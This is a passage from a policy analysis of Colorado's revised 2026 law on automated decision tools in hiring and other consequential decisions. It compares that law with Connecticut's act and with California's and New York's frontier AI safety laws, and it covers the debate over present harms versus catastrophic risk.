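A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The new law covers more technology than the 2024 Act did, since a simple scoring formula can qualify without being AI. It also drops the small-business exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's rules on automated decisions have revenue and data thresholds.

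Other wide exclusions cover advertising, fraud prevention and chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, provided that the chatbot's terms forbid such use. The chatbot exclusion could exempt a general-purpose product such as Grok from the Act. The main duties do not apply to most health care providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that follow Colorado's own rules on algorithms count as compliant with the Act in their insurance business.

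The legislature relied on existing discrimination law to address the liability dispute that had broken the August deal. A developer and a deployer can both be liable under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act or similar state law, and a court divides fault between them according to how responsible each was. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, although both can buy insurance.

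The new Act also provides that compliance with it is no defence to a claim under another law, a question the 2024 Act had left open. EFF had sought this protection for plaintiffs when it asked lawmakers to delete the old presumption of reasonable care.

### The résumé tool under the new Act

The ranking tool in the example would still be covered, because it determines who gets an interview. Consumer Reports had feared that vendors would use the old law's exclusion for a "narrow procedural task" to avoid coverage. The vendor could not easily do this under the 2026 Act, which limits the exclusion to tasks that do not generate inferences about a person or materially influence a decision.

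The employer could notify all 1,000 applicants with one prominent notice on its application page. Within 30 days of the decision, it would have to send each of the 840 rejected applicants a plain description of the tool's role, with instructions for finding out more. Any of them could then ask how to correct wrong data and request a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the result and does not simply defer to the tool. If a tenth of them requested a review and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would spend 28 hours on the reviews. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether that is "commercially reasonable."

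But nobody would have to compare the two groups' pass rates. Each rejected applicant would learn about only one decision, which might not reveal a discriminatory pattern. The vendor must disclose known risks but does not have to test for bias, so a vendor that never looked for bias might have nothing to disclose. An employer that discovered the gap would have no duty under the Act to report it.

Suppose applicants sued, proved unlawful discrimination and won $100,000, and the court assigned 60% of the fault to the vendor. Under the new rule, the vendor would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. Under the joint liability in the August 2025 bill, the applicants could have collected the full $100,000 from either company. The new rule is fairer to a company with a small share of the blame, but the applicants lose part of their award if the other company cannot pay.

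The change is modest for an employer with 40 staff, because the 2024 Act's small-business exemption would generally have left it with few duties beyond notices and appeals.

### Workable reform or loss of prevention

One argument for the 2026 Act is that hospitals, schools, consumer advocates and technology companies all took part in the work group that negotiated it, and the legislature passed a bill after failing twice in 2025. Another is that companies can plan for the duties it gives them. Arnold & Porter advise that firms may be able to adapt their existing privacy programmes to some of the new requirements, which is less burdensome than building a separate system for managing the risk of discrimination.

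Business groups did not fully support the law. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the 2024 bill outright, later urged the attorney general to keep the rules close to the new statute's text. Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, credited the statute with treating human review as protective. This suggests the Chamber preferred the Act to the draft rules, which is some evidence that business found the compromise tolerable.

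EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticised the change as a retreat because the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, while exempting many industries likely to use these systems. EPIC is right about the removals, and the example shows why they matter, since the deleted duties were the ones that would have made a company look for a pattern before anyone complained. The complaint about exemptions is strong for health care and insurance but weaker for hiring, because even hospitals and insurers remain covered when they hire.

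EPIC also said that individuals could not sue over violations of their rights, which is true of the rights to notice, correction and review. The new Act still allows suits under existing discrimination law, but an applicant may struggle to bring one without the testing records that the 2024 Act would have required.

Public enforcement also looks weak. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. EFF's earlier warning that no agency has the staff to pursue every violation is relevant here. The provision giving companies 60 days to fix violations expires in 2030, and the attorney general can already deny that time to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

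### Renewed federal objections

EPIC thought that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed both the duty of care and the diversity exception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, still objected. On 1 July it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, in which it wrote that Colorado's new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. According to Arnold & Porter, the reasoning is that the Colorado law's liability provisions might pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, which might violate the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act, and that federal law might therefore preempt the state's.

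The middle step of the FTC's argument is the weakest. A vendor that removes a useless input from a résumé tool and tells its customers about the change has not deceived anyone. The provisions in question mostly confirm that existing discrimination law applies when a company uses software, so the FTC's argument would be hard to confine to Colorado's AI law. The proposal, which was open for comment until 31 July, did not itself displace the Act, but it gave companies an argument to use in court and made it riskier for developers to change a model without disclosing it.

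### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left important details to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Weiser's office filed a first draft on 11 August and planned to circulate a revision by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revised draft is dated 6 October, and the office held a hearing about it on 26 October.

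The August draft put back some of what the legislature had taken out. The Act requires a description of the tool's role but does not expressly require the reasons for a rejection. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required employers to state the principal reasons specifically, not just cite their "internal standards or policies". An employer that relied on a score would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. An employer that could not accurately explain the main reasons for the tool's influence would have been in violation. This would have made it hard to use a ranking model that neither the vendor nor the employer can interpret. The draft allowed but did not require employers to publish aggregate statistics on the tool's outputs, so the gap between the two groups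 could still have gone unnoticed.

The October revision presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation, since a recruiter might independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That criticism is fair, but an employer can show how the recruiter decided much more easily than an applicant can, and the draft let the employer rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

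The Chamber also said that naming every source of personal data was infeasible, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." At the hearing, technology and banking groups were among those that raised concerns about the short timetable and possible conflicts with other laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, which testified the same day, called the proposed rules a positive step but said many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

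Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Under the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, a rank, score or recommendation about a person is presumed to materially influence a hiring decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The presumption hardly affects the résumé tool in the example, which plainly decides who gets an interview. It matters more to an employer whose recruiters read every résumé but can see the tool's score as they read, because that employer now has to show that its recruiters exercised real judgement.

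If 19 November counts as the date of final adoption, xAI's motion is due by 17 December. Unless the court also rules by that day, the Act will take effect on 1 January while its only public enforcer is still barred from acting on new violations.

### Connecticut's different approach to testing

Connecticut, where the model for Colorado's 2024 Act had failed repeatedly, passed its own law in 2026. The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act focuses on employment. It prevents an employer from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, and it lets courts treat proactive testing for bias as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter. Its first duties began on 1 October. One requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs when they file the advance notices required by federal law, Mills reports.

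Connecticut's act therefore gives an employer using the résumé tool a reason, absent from Colorado's statute, to compare the two groups' pass rates. The employer would not have to make the comparison, and a bad result could become evidence against it, but a court could give it credit for having checked. The same act also protects whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced AI models.

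## Rules against present harms and rules for frontier models

The whistleblower protections in Connecticut's act, unlike its rules on hiring, are frontier-safety regulation, which applies to companies developing the most advanced AI models and aims to prevent catastrophes. Colorado's two laws are harms-based regulation, which addresses injuries that AI causes in everyday uses such as hiring and lending. Several people have argued in Tech Policy Press that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from those injuries. Oduro, who blamed the tech lobby for Colorado's delay, instead treated frontier bills and discrimination bills as complementary.

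### What triggers each kind of law

Colorado's laws apply when a company uses a system, however simple, to help make a consequential decision. Frontier laws apply to models above a certain scale, regardless of how they are used. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Frontier laws therefore bind a small number of developers, while Colorado's laws cover employers, lenders and landlords as well as the vendors that supply them.

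The vendor of the résumé-ranking tool would probably have no duties under a frontier law, because a model that ranks job applications needs far less computing power than a frontier model. If the vendor had built the tool on a leading chatbot model, the law would cover the company that trained that model, but only for catastrophic risks, not for who got an interview. Colorado's laws have the opposite gap. They would not apply if someone asked the same chatbot for help making a pathogen, because nobody would be deciding whether to give anyone a job or a loan.

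The evidence for the two kinds of rules also differs. Discrimination can leave a statistical trace, such as the pass rates of 20% and 12% in the résumé example, and its mechanism is well understood. *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023), a report for New York University's business school, describes a company that trains a hiring model on the résumés of its past successful applicants. If the company used to favour white men, the model may do the same. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that frontier laws describe, so supporters of these laws rely on tests of what models can do and on reasoning about how people might misuse them. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be passed before one happens, but the lack of past cases makes it harder to judge how much regulation is proportionate.

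### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener, a California Democrat, sponsored both California bills in the table. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, also Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of computing power or spending | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same as SB 53 |
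| Who has the most duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same as SB 53 |
| Core duties | Protect the model from cyberattack, be able to shut it down, adopt a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures, report safety incidents |
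| Status | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three. Its duty of "reasonable care" was key to the debate over Governor Gavin Newsom's veto, according to a discussion on Lawfare. California's attorney general would have had to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, much as Colorado's 2024 Act gave companies credit for their compliance work. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, objecting that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms people cause by using them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Newsom similarly wrote in his veto message that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

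Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of reasonable care. It requires large developers to disclose how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite, which legislators at first could not accept, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They won some changes before Hochul signed the act in December, on condition that they amend it the following year to match California's law more closely. The March 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison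 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law still goes further than California's in some respects. For example, a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under the act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

These bills changed in much the same way as Colorado's law. SB 1047 and the 2024 Act both relied on a duty of reasonable care, industry objected, and the laws that replaced them rely mostly on disclosure. But frontier developers must still plan ahead. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Colorado's 2026 Act, due to take effect the same day, will not require the vendor of a hiring tool to test it for bias, although bias is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

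### The argument about attention

In May 2024 Hendrix hosted a discussion with contributors to a journal issue on AI and power. One of them, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticised the "manufactured urgency of AI safety" and argued that when policymakers invite people to talk about speculative risks, they lose time for problems that have testable solutions. Another guest, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, said that nonprofits concerned with the long-term future spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?"

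Others suspect that technology companies would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than rules they would have to obey now. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public warning about extinction from AI soon after suggesting that new European rules might drive the company out of Europe. Those rules concerned copyright, privacy and police use of AI.

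This explains why a company might talk about extinction while no bill is pending, but not why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when California wrote it. Barrett and Hendrix had foreseen this in 2023, advising readers not to be surprised if the industry's support for regulation wavered "once specific proposals are on the table".

Ahmed also argued that instructions for making bioweapons have been on the internet since its beginning, and that a law against AI-assisted weapons might change nothing because building one takes physical resources. That argument depends on how much more a model can help than a web page, and models have become far more capable since 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a contributor's article from March 2025, is dated for the same reason. It warned policymakers against planning around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that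 can match people across most kinds of work, partly because AGI was unlikely in the near term. Ahmed's point about lawmakers' limited time is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast.

### Hendrix's own view

Hendrix's signed work is more moderate than some of the guests' comments. *Safeguarding AI*, which Hendrix wrote with Paul Barrett, warns that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand". It argues that the best way to prepare for any existential threat is to regulate the risks "right in front of us", because rules for today's technology would be a starting point for dealing with worse dangers later. Hendrix and Barrett repeated the argument in an opinion article for The Hill, *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*.

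This argument is about what to do first, and Barrett and Hendrix wrote that their priorities made sense even for someone who feared that AI might one day threaten humanity. They also claimed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, posed no such threat in themselves, and quoted the computer scientist Calvin Newport, who said a super-intelligent system would not take that form. After three more years of rapid progress in language models, that claim looks much less certain, but their case for starting with present risks need not depend on it.

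*Safeguarding AI* lists cyberattacks on banks and power plants among present risks, alongside bias. These overlap with the attacks on critical infrastructure that supporters of SB 1047 feared. It also calls for companies to hold back generative AI systems until they have proved them safe and effective, which is more than SB 53 demands. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the paper as a case against regulating frontier models.

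Hendrix's remarks as a podcast host are more sceptical in tone. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the discussion with Ahmed and Metcalf, Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked participants in a Senate forum for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Hendrix suggested that Congress might be absorbing the ideas the guests had criticised, and added "follow the money" to their advice for policymakers. Hendrix also called the choice between criticising AI and appreciating its opportunities a "false choice".

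The following year, in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), Hendrix called AGI "a powerful elixir for politicians" because it seems to offer them an endless supply of scientists, soldiers and workers. That remark was about AGI's promise, not its dangers. Hendrix did not say in any of these places that frontier laws crowd out laws against discrimination.

### What discrimination law cannot reach

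Supporters of frontier laws can answer that rules on hiring and lending start too late and cover too little. An advocate of SB 1047 wrote in *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices*, published in the Santa Monica Daily Press, that the bill was about AI that could help create bioweapons or crash critical infrastructure. Impact assessments don't address this kind of misuse, because the people responsible will not write them. A discrimination law applies once a company uses a system to make decisions about people, but a model may be dangerous before it has any customers, and its own developer may not know. Barrett and Hendrix quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worrying in 2023 that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

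Even the stricter bill that EPIC wanted, with an outright ban and a right to sue, would not have addressed cyberattacks or pathogens. Discrimination law therefore cannot replace frontier law, but that does not mean legislators should take up frontier law first.

Opponents of Colorado-style bills answer that civil rights law already covers biased decisions. Governor Youngkin gave this as one reason for vetoing Virginia's bill. The strongest version of the argument is that the law applies to what an employer does, whatever tool it uses, so an employer whose software unlawfully screens out women is as liable as one that does it with a paper test. Brennen told Lima-Strong, more narrowly, that state law may already cover some uses of AI by health insurers. Barrett and Hendrix also wanted agencies to enforce existing laws before creating new forms of oversight, but they listed criminal, consumer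 protection, privacy and antitrust law, not civil rights law.

The argument is right about liability but does not solve the problem of detection, because existing law does not generally require an employer to compare the two groups' pass rates. It has also become weaker as federal agencies have turned against disparate impact, the part of civil rights law that best fits a tool nobody meant to be biased.

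### Do the two compete?

In July 2025 Brennen told Lima-Strong that bills on algorithmic discrimination had largely collapsed outside Democratic states, while the RAISE Act's passage had brought "renewed interest" in frontier bills. Wiener had added some similar provisions to SB 53, and a legislator, Brennen thought in Michigan, had introduced a comparable bill. Brennen cautioned that no state had fully enacted a frontier law. Within six months, two states had done so. By then Colorado had postponed its discrimination law and was trying to rewrite it.

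Youngkin, Lamont and Capriglione did not give up discrimination bills to make room for frontier ones, though that timing fits the idea that one cause gained at the other's expense. Youngkin objected to the cost of Virginia's bill, and Lamont did not want Connecticut to go first. Capriglione rewrote the Texas bill after pushback that Brennen said came largely from fellow Republicans, along with many civil society groups. Legislators also kept writing discrimination bills. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026) listed a Hawaii bill requiring risk programmes and testing for algorithmic discrimination alongside a New Jersey bill requiring AI safety tests. Competition for time may be more serious in Congress, which passes far fewer technology laws and was Ahmed's main concern.

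A better explanation is that frontier laws are easier to pass. They impose their main duties on a few very large companies, so a local employer or hospital has little reason to lobby against them. They also avoid the word "discrimination", which Brennen and Tsukayama suspected had put off Republicans.

A governor may still sign a frontier law and treat the job as done. The Governor of California's announcement of SB 53 (2025) states that the federal government had failed to pass "comprehensive, sensible AI policy" and that SB 53 "fills this gap". The law fills only part of the gap, because it does nothing for someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a job.

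Oduro writes that industry fought both kinds of rules with the same warnings about innovation. The article's examples are SB 1047, the RAISE Act, which Oduro calls a "stripped down version" of SB 1047, a 2021 California bill on automated decision systems, and the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. Later reports support this account for frontier bills. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions of dollars opposing SB 53, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the RAISE Act were partly due to industry pressure.

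The opposition was not identical, though. Microsoft and IBM had welcomed Colorado's 2024 Act, and many of the businesses that fought it were not technology companies. Developers told California to regulate the use of AI instead of its development, and then the largest of them refused to share liability for its use in Colorado. If accused of inconsistency, they could reasonably reply that they wanted the law in both states to hold the user responsible and not the developer, a position that would also suit their interests.

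Some groups support action on both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organisation, which concentrates on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the federal moratorium, received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, as Lima-Strong disclosed. Its report nevertheless counted Colorado's 2024 Act among the "public interest" laws that the moratorium threatened. A moratorium would have endangered both kinds of state law, which gave their supporters a practical reason to work together, though opposing it is not the same as campaigning for a discrimination law. Connecticut's legislators went further and put hiring rules and protections for frontier whistleblowers in the same act.
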